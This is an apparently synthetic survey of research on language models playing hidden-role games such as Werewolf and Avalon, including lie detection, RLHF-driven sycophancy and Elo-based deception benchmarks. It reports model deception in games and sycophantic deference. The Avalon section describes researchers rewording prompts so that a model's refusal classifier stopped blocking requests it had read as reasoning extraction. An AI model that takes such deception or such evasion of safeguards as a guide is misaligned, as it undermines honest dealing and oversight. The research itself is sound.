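# Resistance of Language Models to Manipulation in Social Deduction Games

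## How hidden-role games work and what resistance to manipulation means

Social deduction games are party games in which a few players secretly hold hostile roles and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Andrew Plotkin gave it a werewolf theme in 1997, and the game is now known as both Mafia and Werewolf. The hostile minority knows who is on which side, while the majority starts out knowing almost nothing and has to work it out from a conversation in which some of the speakers are lying.

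Researchers now have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games against one another. They want to know how well models recognise lies, whether another player can argue a model out of a correct belief, and whether a model that persuades well is also hard to persuade. To understand the experiments in later sections, readers will need the rules of the games, a few definitions, and some arithmetic about the results that luck or sound reasoning would produce.

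### A game of Werewolf

A moderator, either a person or a program, deals each player a secret role. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) presents an eight-player version of Werewolf for language models, with two Werewolves, four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. The Werewolves know each other's roles, while everyone else starts out knowing only their own.

Play alternates between night and day. At night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer learns the role of a player they choose. If the Doctor has protected the victim, nobody dies. In the morning the moderator announces the outcome and the living players start to argue. Anyone may claim any role, so a Werewolf can pose as the Seer. The real Seer has to decide whether to speak up, because a Seer who goes public is the obvious next victim.

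The day ends with a vote. A player who receives a majority of the votes leaves the game, and if no one does, everyone stays. Rule sets differ on whether the moderator then reveals the departing player's role. The village wins by voting out every Werewolf. The Werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number, because the village can no longer outvote them.

Avalon, a 2012 game with a King Arthur theme, has no killing. A rotating leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the team, and its members secretly play a pass or a fail card. In most quests a single fail card makes the quest fail, so a failure proves that at least one evil player was on the team. The full game includes Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil, and an Assassin who tries to identify him. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops both roles and uses three good players and two evil ones.

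In Among Us, a 2018 video game, Crewmates complete tasks around a map while Impostors kill them out of sight, and the survivors meet from time to time to discuss and vote. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turns it into a text game in which the players describe their movements and suspicions. Players can base an accusation on something they saw happen, which ordinary Villagers in Werewolf can never do.

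Blood on the Clocktower (2022) gives each player a character with its own ability. Dead players can keep talking and have one last vote each. A neutral Storyteller may give false information to players who are "drunk" or "poisoned", so an honest player can report something untrue.

In all four games the word *deceiver* fits any player whose hidden role gives it a reason to mislead the others.

### How a language model plays

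A program runs the game and sends each model text. Clocktower Radio, a site where models play Blood on the Clocktower against each other, explains in *How It Works* that it shows the model the current state of the game and asks what it would like to do.

The prompt given to a model in these games can be elaborate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, ran Werewolf with seven players, two of them werewolves. Their prompt contained the rules, the player's role, the 15 most recent messages, some older messages that a filter had selected as informative, the model's own summary of the situation, advice from earlier games, and an instruction to reason step by step. The model needed the summary because the whole history would not fit into the prompt. If the summary leaves out a fact, the resulting mistake can look like gullibility to an observer.

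The model's output has a private part and a public part. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) gives each player a scratchpad that the researchers can read but the other players cannot. In one example, a Werewolf notes privately that one player is defending it and is probably a Villager, but publicly casts suspicion on someone else. Bailis and colleagues have players bid to speak, from 0 ("I would like to observe") to 4 (someone has addressed the player, who must answer), and the highest bidder goes next. They also shuffle the list of names at each vote, because models in earlier work tended to pick the first or last name.

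### What the games let researchers measure

The program running the game records every player's role, so a researcher can mark each belief and vote right or wrong, which is seldom possible when people argue outside a game. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* introduced Werewolf as the public platform's first team game to run entirely on natural language. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the game is also used in security research, to test whether models detect manipulation without any real-world consequences.

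Players' roles are a more reliable ground truth than their statements, because a deceiver says many true things and a villager can be honestly mistaken. Saad and colleagues define deception by intent: to advance its own goal, the deceiver leads someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. To identify intent, Agarwal and colleagues ask each speaker to label its own statement as honest or deceptive, and to classify any deception as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. These labels depend on accurate self-reports, but the list is still useful because it includes omission and misdirection, which don't require a false statement. *Manipulation* therefore means any attempt to steer another player's belief or vote against that player's interest, whether by false statements or by misleading use of true ones.

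Researchers can measure players' beliefs before the official vote. Bailis and colleagues take a trial vote after every utterance; these votes do not count in the game, and the players do not remember them. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stop the game at an accusation and ask an observing model to rate the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). They then ask the model how far the accusation has shifted each rating.

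### Four abilities behind one result

Suppose seven players begin a game: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. A Villager dies on the first night, leaving six players. Ilya, a Werewolf, claims to be the Doctor. Dana, the real Doctor, knows he is lying and writes in her private notes that he is almost certainly a Werewolf. Ilya then points out that three players already want to vote Petra out, that a vote without a majority removes nobody, and that the Werewolves will kill again tonight whatever happens. All of this is true, but none of it is evidence against Petra. Dana does not want to reveal her role or let the day end without removing anyone, so she casts the fourth vote against Petra, who is a Villager. The Werewolves kill again that night, which leaves two Werewolves against two other players and wins them the game.

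*Lie detection* is judging correctly which statements are false or which players are deceivers. Dana did this. *Resistance* is keeping a correct belief, and acting on it, when another player argues against it. Dana kept her belief but voted with the liar. She would also have failed at resistance if Ilya had talked her out of the belief. Her vote would have been the same, so a researcher could distinguish the two failures only by reading her private notes.

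*Vigilance* means accepting helpful information and rejecting harmful information from the same kind of source, which here is a player who claims a special role and can't prove it. Suppose Tom, the real Seer, had announced that he checked Ilya overnight and found a Werewolf. A player who distrusts everyone would not be fooled by Ilya, but would also ignore Tom's accurate report. An experiment in which every argument is bad cannot measure vigilance, because a player who stubbornly rejected everything would get a perfect score.

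*Persuasive ability* is how often a player gets others to believe or do what it wants, whether or not the belief is true. Ilya has a lot of this ability, and Tom needs it just as much, because a Seer can't help the village if nobody believes him.

The record of this game would show only that the village lost. Yang and colleagues object that win rates give little insight into the communication that produced the win. A win rate also depends on the opponents, so a village that beats clumsy liars might still lose to good ones. The usual remedy is a crossed tournament, in which each model plays each role against many others, so that one side's skill can be measured separately from the other's.

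### Elo ratings

Many of these tournaments condense their results into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. In its standard form, a player with rating *A* should beat a player with rating *B* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that chance to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. After each game, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's chance of winning before the game and K is a constant. If K is 32, a player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 24 points, while the opponent would have gained about 8 by winning. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the ratings at once, so the order of the games does not affect them.

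Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, and a model with a high rating among weak models may not be strong itself. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that such ratings rank models against each other and don't measure how they compare with people.

Models with similar overall ratings can also perform very differently in each role. On the Clocktower Radio leaderboard, which uses Bradley–Terry ratings with an average of 1,500, the top two models are rated 1,747 and 1,743. The first won 76% of its games as Good and 74% as Evil, while the second won 88% as Good and only 58% as Evil. They played only 34 and 26 matches, respectively, and each rating has a margin of about 100 points, so the exact split may change with more games. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, on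 a French startup's Werewolf tournament, gives each model separate ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. This helps separate performance by role, but a villager rating still combines lie detection, resistance, vigilance and the ability to get true warnings believed.

### What chance predicts, and what one accusation is worth

In a seven-player game with two Werewolves, a villager who votes at random among the other six players picks a Werewolf 2 times in 6. If a night kill comes first, five others remain and the chance is 2 in 5. In Saad and colleagues' five-player Avalon, it is 2 in 4. A model that names a deceiver half the time is therefore well above chance in the seven-player game but exactly at chance in Avalon.

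A village that votes at random is much less likely to win a whole game than to get a single vote right. If the seven-player game without special roles begins with a night and a random living player is removed each day, the village must remove a Werewolf on the first day (a 2 in 6 chance), because a miss lets the Werewolves equal the villagers in number overnight. On the second day, it must remove the other Werewolf from among four players (a 1 in 4 chance). Its chance of winning the game is therefore 1 in 12.

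Bailis and colleagues simulated their eight-player game 100,000 times with no exchange of information, and the village won 1.2% of the time. When the simulated Seer announced every Werewolf it found and the villagers believed it blindly, the village won every game. Nobody lied to those villagers, but the result shows how much a village loses if it guards against lies by believing nobody.

How far, then, should a single accusation move a villager? Let the villager start with a probability of 1/3 that Petra is a Werewolf. Somebody accuses her. Suppose that such an accusation comes with probability 0.6 if she is a Werewolf and 0.3 if she is a villager. Bayes' rule gives

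(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2.

The accusation is twice as likely against a Werewolf as against a villager, so it doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1.

This calculation assumes the accuser is honest. Suppose there is instead a 1/3 chance that the accuser is a deceiver, who would accuse Petra with probability 0.6 whatever her role. The probability of the accusation stays at 0.6 if she is a Werewolf, but rises to 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 if she is a villager. The probability that she is a Werewolf, given the accusation, then falls from 1/2 to 3/7, or about 0.43. If deceivers never accuse their own partners, the accusation has a probability of 0.4 in both cases, and the villager's estimate should stay at 1/3. An accusation from a *known* deceiver who never accuses partners would prove that Petra is not a Werewolf.

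(These sums treat the two players' roles as independent. An exact count, which allows for there being only two Werewolves among the six, gives 0.57, 0.42 and 0.36 in place of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33.)

The accusation is also evidence about the accuser. In the case where deceivers accuse regardless of the target, they accuse more often than honest players do, so the probability that the accuser is a Werewolf should rise from 1/3 to 3/7. This is why it is useful to ask about both players, as Yang and colleagues do. The rates of 0.6 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a real game, so a researcher can seldom say that a belief moved by exactly the right amount. It is easier to see that a model's belief moved just as far for an accuser it distrusted as for one it trusted, which is hard to defend under any plausible rates.

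### Hits, false alarms and the human record

A *hit* is a lie or deceiver that the judge correctly flags. A *false alarm* is an honest statement or player that the judge flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, because a player who accuses everybody has a perfect hit rate but also flags every honest player. False alarms reveal *over-suspicion*, the distrust of honest players or statements.

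People are poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths correctly, so they mistook 39% of the truths for lies. If 10 of 100 statements were lies, a judge with these rates would flag about 5 of the lies and 35 of the truths, and fewer than one in eight flagged statements would be a lie.

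Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, offers an explanation for this lean towards belief. It holds that people take what they hear as true unless something prompts them to consider deceit. Levine (2021) notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people catch almost no lies without such a prompt. His favourite example is that participants in experiments almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as one of them.

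Players in a social deduction game know from the rules that someone may be lying, but this may help them less than one would expect. In Levine's early experiments with Steven McCornack, *forewarning* people that someone might be lying or holding something back reduced their lean towards belief but did not remove it. *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception* reports a similar result from face-to-face play, where the detectives knew that their counterpart would lie but still judged true statements more accurately (59%) than false ones (53%).

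Suspicion does not clearly help either. Levine finds that suspicious people catch more lies but also reject more truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. He recommends being suspicious in the right situations and thinking critically about what the speaker said, which is close to vigilance.

The 54% figure is only a rough benchmark for language models. In much of the research behind it, people judged strangers by their manner, which is a poor guide to whether someone is lying. Levine argues that people do much better when they can check a statement against known facts and weigh the speaker's motives. A model in a text game has no faces or voices to judge, but it can use the rules, which define each side's goals, and check the record of claims and votes for contradictions. A score of 54% would therefore be poor in that setting.

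## Four explanations of why a model is deceived

A model in a text game can check what players say against the rules and the record of votes, but liars still fool it. Some researchers think models are bad at spotting lies. Others think models can recognize bad advice but follow it anyway. A third group expects models to be fooled less often as they get better at reasoning, and a fourth doubts that game scores reveal much about any of this.

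### Weak detection

Agarwal and colleagues built the WOLF benchmark around the hypothesis that "deception scales more quickly than detection", meaning that as models improve, their lying improves faster than their ability to catch lies. Curvo (2025) had already suggested this in *The Traitors*, which simulates a game where a few traitors mislead a faithful majority. In that game, GPT-4 deceived others well but was itself easy to deceive. Agarwal and colleagues cite both this game and MASK, an honesty test in which larger models concealed their lies better without necessarily becoming more honest.

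There is good reason to expect such a gap. A Werewolf knows which side everyone is on and needs only one story that fits what the village has seen. A villager has to weigh that story against several others, some of them from honest players who are mistaken. According to *AVCORP*, good detection requires working out what a player believes, what the player wants the detector to believe, and why the player wants that.

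If detection is the problem, a deceived villager believes something false. It should name the wrong player in its private notes, and it should do about as badly when it only reads a transcript and nobody argues with it. Making it more suspicious would not help much, because it would doubt honest players too.

Weak detection in one model can't establish the hypothesis, though, because the hypothesis is about growth. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, compared open models of different sizes in Among Us and found the reverse, with larger models better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. WOLF's use of self-reported labels is another difficulty, because if a villager labels its own cautious remark as an omission, a listener who trusts that villager is marked down.

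### Misplaced trust

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave models practical tasks, such as choosing a good deal from online listings that included a scam, along with an adviser who might be helpful or malicious. The models often followed malicious advice. But when asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), they generally rated bad advice below good advice. The researchers conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted the adviser instead.

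A model may be deceived even though it is able to tell that the advice is bad. It might recognise the bad advice and defer to the adviser anyway, or it might not check until somebody asks. Robinson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In both cases, a deceived model should give the right answer when questioned and still do the wrong thing. A reminder that the adviser may be manipulative should help, because the model already has the judgement it needs, but greater skill at the task might not help at all.

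This explanation is harder to apply to social deduction games. A model can inspect a scam listing's price and description without thinking about the adviser. In Werewolf, the value of voting Petra out depends on her hidden role, so a villager can hardly judge the advice without judging the players. A vote that contradicts a player's private notes isn't always a sign of trust, either. In the earlier example, Dana knew a man was lying but voted with him because she did not want to reveal her own role.

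### How training on approval might create that trust

Robinson and colleagues tentatively suggest that the trust comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get a higher score, or reward, from the second model. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may become *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. It might then also go along with other speakers.

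Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training would have this effect. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model would agree with probability p before this training. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns reward a and every correction earns reward c. The probability of agreement after training is then

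p′ = p·e^(βa) / (p·e^(βa) + (1 − p)·e^(βc)).

With invented values of p = 0.3, a = 1 and c = 0, agreement rises to 0.54 when β is 1 and to 0.76 when β is 2. If corrections earned more than agreement, agreement would fall. A model that almost never agreed at first would rise only from 0.01 to about 0.03 when β is 1. Real rewards vary within each group of answers, and strong training gives extra weight to the highest ones. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average.

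The argument depends on whether people prefer agreement when they are wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. They found a weak overall preference for agreement, which was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When the user made a false moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured answers that endorsed it, while annotators for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, slightly favoured answers that didn't.

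Bhattacharjee and colleagues identify two other sources of sycophancy. The first is automated judges whose grading instructions emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. Training a small model with these instructions made it somewhat more sycophantic. The second is a profile of the user placed just before the question. Models agreed inappropriately more often when the profile appeared there, an effect that involved no training.

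These findings narrow the RLHF explanation without ruling it out. Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. But that preference has to hold when the claim is false, and whether it does seems to depend on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

Agreeing with a user is also different from trusting an opponent, and neither a Werewolf nor the adviser in Robinson and colleagues' experiments is the user. Robinson and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiments can't show whether the trust came from RLHF or was there before. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) offers an account based on accommodation, the ordinary habit of accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. A model could learn that habit from human writing, without encouragement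 from raters. Testing the same model against the same liar before and after RLHF would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Reasoning ability

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. Newer models did much better than older ones. Patel attributes this to better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning, which suggests that resistance to manipulation may improve as models become more capable in general.

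A lie has to fit every earlier claim, vote and death, and each new fact could contradict it. A player who remembers more of the game and follows the implications further should therefore catch more contradictions. Google reports that the leading models in its Werewolf tournament could spot mismatches between what players claimed and how they voted, and hopes that this research will lead to agents that protect people from bad actors.

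Some researchers hope to speed up this improvement by training models on the games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for winning, which the rules of the game determine, so they needed no human or automated judge. The models got better at both finding hidden players and hiding, but only the improvement at finding carried over to an opponent they had not met in training. He, Li and colleagues suspect that the models' deception had adapted to the training opponent's habits. In some games, the trained models also checked claims against the public record more often, a habit that is useful against almost any opponent.

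Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also expect training to help, but they are less confident about rewarding wins. A win depends on reading people, speaking well, coordinating votes and how the other players respond, so a model learns little from winning about what it did well. They got more reliable improvement by rewarding correct judgements about hidden roles.

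If resistance to deception depends on reasoning ability, stronger models should resist the *same* liars better, and in more than one game. Patel's overall ratings can't establish this alone, because a model can also raise its rating by lying better. One of his examples shows how reasoning can backfire. The leader of the evil team accuses an accomplice, and the villagers trust the leader once they learn that the accomplice was evil. They reasoned sensibly from the assumption that evil players protect each other, and better reasoning from that assumption would only have made them trust the leader more.

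### Surface cues

Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that ordinary Werewolf can't show whether a model understands other players. Because the game has only two sides, every suspicious sign points to the same side, so a model that has learned to associate hesitation with guilt will often cast the same vote as one that has worked out what each player wants. Mittal calls this the "cue-sufficiency problem". On this account, a model's good record may last only until a liar learns to avoid the usual signs or the rules change what those signs mean.

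Mittal therefore adds a Jester, who wins only if the village votes the Jester out. A suspicious player might now be a Werewolf to remove or a Jester to leave alone. The test is especially clear for the Werewolves because they know each other. A suspicious player who isn't a Werewolf's partner must be either the Jester or an innocent villager, and helping to vote out the Jester loses the game immediately. A model that considers other players' goals should be wary of joining the majority, while one that follows cues will join it. Mittal also ran a version without the Jester to check that the model wasn't just bad at Werewolf.

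One weakness of this argument is that a cue is useful only if liars display it. In Mittal's games one model played every role, so clumsy Werewolves could have made cue-reading look more effective than it is. Winning at ordinary Werewolf against skilled liars would be better evidence of understanding.

Sceptics can also argue that any win depends on a mixture of abilities. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, impostors in Among Us mostly equivocated, and their deception rarely improved their win rate. Mirakhor found that ratings in that game barely reflected how well impostors deceived, but did reflect how well crewmates detected them. That result supports the sceptics' doubts about scores for lying but counts against their doubts about scores for detection.

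### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. A model might detect lies poorly because it relies on surface cues. Better reasoning could improve its judgement while its training still made it too willing to defer. Detection could also improve while the detection gap widened, if a new model caught last year's liars more often than its predecessor did but caught liars of its own generation less often.

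The explanations conflict most sharply over what a deceived model believes. If detection is weak, the model has the wrong answer, whereas if trust is misplaced, it has the right answer, or could easily reach it, but doesn't use it. These two explanations can't both account for the same mistake, although each might account for some mistakes.

Researchers also disagree about whether greater general ability makes models harder to deceive. Patel's reading implies that it does, but misplaced trust could persist in very capable models if they are all trained similarly. If Mittal is right, apparent progress might also disappear once familiar cues stop working.

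### Six questions that could decide between them

If a model misjudges who is lying even when it only reads a transcript, that would support weak detection as the explanation. If it judges correctly but votes badly, that would point to misplaced trust. If it judges well until the meaning of a suspicious sign changes, it was probably relying on cues.

Researchers can help distinguish misplaced trust from a detection problem by recording a model's belief before and after a liar argues with it, along with its vote afterward. If the model starts with the right answer and follows the liar without receiving new evidence, that suggests misplaced trust, provided the model had no tactical reason for its vote. If it never had the right answer, it has a detection problem.

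**Do stronger models resist better?** Testing this requires pitting every model against the same set of liars. If resistance improves steadily with model strength, that would favour the reasoning explanation, while no improvement would count against it. If stronger models resist old liars better but fall further behind new ones, Agarwal and colleagues' hypothesis about growth would also be correct.

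**Are resisting and persuading the same ability?** The weak-detection explanation implies that a model can be good at one and bad at the other, since it describes models that lie well but detect lies poorly. If general reasoning drives both, models that persuade well should usually be hard to persuade. The misplaced-trust explanation predicts little connection, because deferring to others doesn't necessarily make a model less convincing.

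**Does distrust also fall on honest players?** If a warning makes a model reject lies and true reports equally often, the model has become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart, as one would expect if detection is weak. If the model rejects more lies and still accepts true reports, it could tell them apart all along, which favours the misplaced trust explanation. Under the reasoning explanation, stronger models should accept fewer lies and reject fewer true reports. Accusations that fall mainly on honest players who hesitate or hedge would suggest that the model relies on cues.

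If training on one game makes models harder to deceive in other games and in practical work, this would be strong evidence for the reasoning explanation. Gains that disappear when the rules change would support Mittal's explanation. A model that is careful in Werewolf but gullible with an adviser at work might be trusting by default, since it is told that Werewolf includes liars but gets no such warning in an ordinary task. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) studied *motivational vigilance*, or taking a speaker's motives into account. Models did this well in controlled tests but less well with realistic material such as online advertising, so good results in a game may overstate how careful a model will be elsewhere.

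## How well models tell who is lying

If liars fool models because models are bad at spotting lies, a model should misjudge players even when nobody is trying to change its mind. Some researchers check this by asking players whom they suspect during a game. Others give a model the transcript and ask who the deceivers were. Models usually beat chance with both methods, but the margin depends heavily on who wrote the dialogue and what the researchers counted as a lie.

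### Suspicion during a game

For WOLF, Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games of Werewolf with two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Their paper, from December 2025, doesn't name the model that played. Speakers label their own statements, and after each one every other player decides whether to flag it as deceptive and rates it from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception). The program keeps a running score of how much each listener suspects each speaker:

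new score = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old score.

Suppose Dana's score for Ilya is 0.30 and he says something she rates 0.90. The score rises to 0.72. If his next remark is bland and she rates it 0.20, the score falls to about 0.36. The two latest statements carry 91% of the weight, so a contradiction Dana caught on the first day barely affects his score once he has made a few harmless remarks.

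Average suspicion of Werewolves still rose, from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed around 44–46%. From the third round on, the margins of error for Werewolves and Villagers no longer overlapped. But the average game had only 2.6 rounds of voting, so the difference became clear at about the time many games were ending. Of the 100 games, the Werewolves won 70, the village won 10, and 20 had no winner. The village's win rate was poor, but well above the 1.2% in the simulation by Bailis and colleagues, where players had the same roles but exchanged no information.

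### What the gap means in hits and false alarms

A gap of about 17 points in average suspicion doesn't show how often a listener is right. For that, one has to look at the flags. Across all the judgements that Agarwal and colleagues tabulate, listeners flagged 702 deceptive statements and missed 526, and they flagged 213 honest statements and passed 270. That is a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 44%. (The overall averages in the paper are a little worse, with 48% of deceptive statements flagged and 52% of judgements correct.)

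The paper also reports a precision of about 72%, meaning that 72% of the flagged statements were deceptive. That is only slightly better than flagging every statement, which would have had a precision of 69% because speakers had marked that share of all statements as deceptive. Another measure in the paper, which doesn't depend on how common lies are, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen honest one. It was between 0.55 and 0.58, where random guessing would give 0.5.

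Part of the problem is that players labeled their own statements. Villagers marked 71% of theirs as deceptive and Werewolves marked 76%, apparently because Villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions. A listener who could identify every Werewolf would therefore score badly against these labels. Comparing how often listeners flagged each role avoids this problem, but listeners still failed to separate honest players from Werewolves. They flagged 60% of the Werewolves' statements and 50% of the Villagers'. They flagged the Seer (62%) and the Doctor (61%), both honest players with a secret to keep, about as often as the Werewolves. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% after the Seer revealed what they knew.

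Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with Werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, while the tables cover 324 statements and put that rate at 76%. The Doctor's average suspicion is 61% in one table but about 45% in the trend over rounds. The text describes outright fabrications as the easiest lies to catch, yet listeners flagged 40% of them and 51% of honest statements. Until someone reconciles these figures, the rising suspicion of Werewolves is best treated as tentative evidence.

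### Naming both evil players in Avalon

Saad and colleagues (November 2026) score models against the players' actual roles, which avoids the problem with self-reported labels. The tested model plays the Investigator, one of the three good players in five-player Avalon. After each quest, it reads the record of leaders, teams, votes and results, and what the other four players said, then names the players it thinks are evil. Only the model's answer at the end of the game is scored, and it is correct only if it names both evil players and nobody else. The other four players form six possible pairs, so a random guess is correct 16.7% of the time.

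A model could get somewhat further by using the quest record, without reading any dialogue. For example, if the Investigator goes on a two-person quest and it fails, the other player must be evil. But the record alone identifies the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games in the corpus. In the other 238, a random guess among the pairs the record allows would be right 28.9% of the time.

Saad and colleagues tested four large commercial models from 2026 on 25 games kept out of training. They also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, before and after training it for this task.

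| Model | Correct, of 25 | Ended in round 3, of 10 | Ended in round 4, of 5 | Ended in round 5, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, same prompt, untrained | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

All the models did far better than chance. Their ranking is less certain, because 25 games is a small sample. A score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of about 52% to 86%, and a score of 12 with about 30% to 66%. Claude's score comes from a second run. In the first, the model refused to continue in 16 of the games, and Anthropic's system classified the requests as attempts to extract its reasoning. Saad and colleagues replaced phrases such as "reasoning trace" with "report" and ran all 25 games again.

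The four commercial models were right in 32 of 40 attempts at games that ended in the third round, but in only 20 of 40 at games that went to the fifth, where they had more to read. In a three-round game, every quest goes the same way. In longer games, the evil players have passed some quests, sometimes to avoid suspicion, so the record is harder to interpret.

These models only read and judged, so their failures did not come from being worn down by arguments aimed at them. This supports weak detection as at least part of the explanation. The information needed to identify the right pair was usually available. Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write careful analyses of every round without seeing the roles, and these named the right pair in 23 of the same 25 games. That score is somewhat inflated, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of each analysis and the model that chose between them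 knew the roles.

### How a small model caught up

Those analyses became the training material. For each player, GPT-5.4 had to argue both that the player was good and that the player was evil, choose one of five levels of suspicion, and describe what the player seemed to believe. For strong suspects, it also described what the player was trying to make the Investigator believe. Qwen3-8B was first trained to imitate the analyses from 225 other games. Imitation alone achieved little, and the version that later scored highest still got only 12 of the 25 games right at this stage, no more than before training.

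The larger gain came from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The first scoring scheme failed because it rewarded over-suspicion. It gave full marks on several items for filling in the required fields, even if the model had identified no one, and partial credit for a list that contained the evil players plus some innocent ones. One version of the model then named about three of the four players in each round. It identified 91% of the evil players, but only 62% of its accusations were right, and it named the exact pair in a third of the games.

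Saad and colleagues then changed the scheme to reward a correct verdict on every player, and to check that the evil players received more suspicion than the good ones. The model went back to naming about two players. The best version, which also had to identify the tactic behind each player's statement, reached 18 of 25 in a single training run. The version without tactics averaged 16 over three runs. The improvement fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that models learn more reliably when rewarded for judging roles correctly than when rewarded for winning.

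### Games between people

Saad and colleagues also tried the small model on 20 Avalon games that people had played. In these games the Investigator has five candidates instead of four, so a random guess is right one time in ten. The best trained version got 7 games right. The untrained model got 4 right with the same kind of prompt but 8 with the other kind.

Training helped during the games. In an average round, the trained model caught 64% of the evil players, up from 38%, and about half of its accusations were correct both before and after training. But it had also become readier to accuse, which hurt its answers at the end of the game. In 5 of the 20 games it didn't name exactly two players and so could not be right, while the untrained model always named two. The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. With shorter instructions that didn't say how many players to name, the untrained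 model was right in only 1 game, down from 8.

The model could be expected to do worse on human games, which differ from its training games in several ways. Language models wrote all the training dialogue. A program fixed the quest results in advance, every proposed team went ahead, and each speaker received a skill level and one of 37 tactics. Evil players with low skill were supposed to give themselves away by contradicting themselves. A detector trained on such material may learn how GPT-5.2, which wrote most of the chosen dialogue, portrays a liar. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception. The human games also included Merlin and other special roles that were absent from training. The four commercial models have no scores on the human games, so it is unknown whether they would also have done worse.

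### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared how well models lie with how well they catch liars, which can't be done from accuracy on one set of transcripts. It used 2,054 text games, each with five crewmates and two impostors drawn from 18 models, ranging from Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) to o3 (April 2025). Each model has a Deception Elo from its games as an impostor and a Detection Elo from its games as a crewmate. Both use the standard Elo formula, except that each player is rated against the average rating of the other side.

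Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both early 2025), were much better impostors than the others but about level with smaller and older models as crewmates. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted the ratings against release dates, they found that deception ratings rose with newer models but detection ratings did not. A separate set of 400 games gave a similar result. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better as an impostor, while the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Both models were released in December 2024.

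This is the best-known evidence that lying has outpaced detection, but the Detection Elo is a loose measure of detection. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so a model that does this efficiently gains rating without suspecting anybody. In addition, a crewmate is one of five and an impostor is one of two, so a single good detector affects the result less than a single good liar. Even if models differed equally in both skills, their detection ratings would probably be closer together than their deception ratings. Mirakhor's finding that larger open models were better detectors in the same game is another reason for caution.

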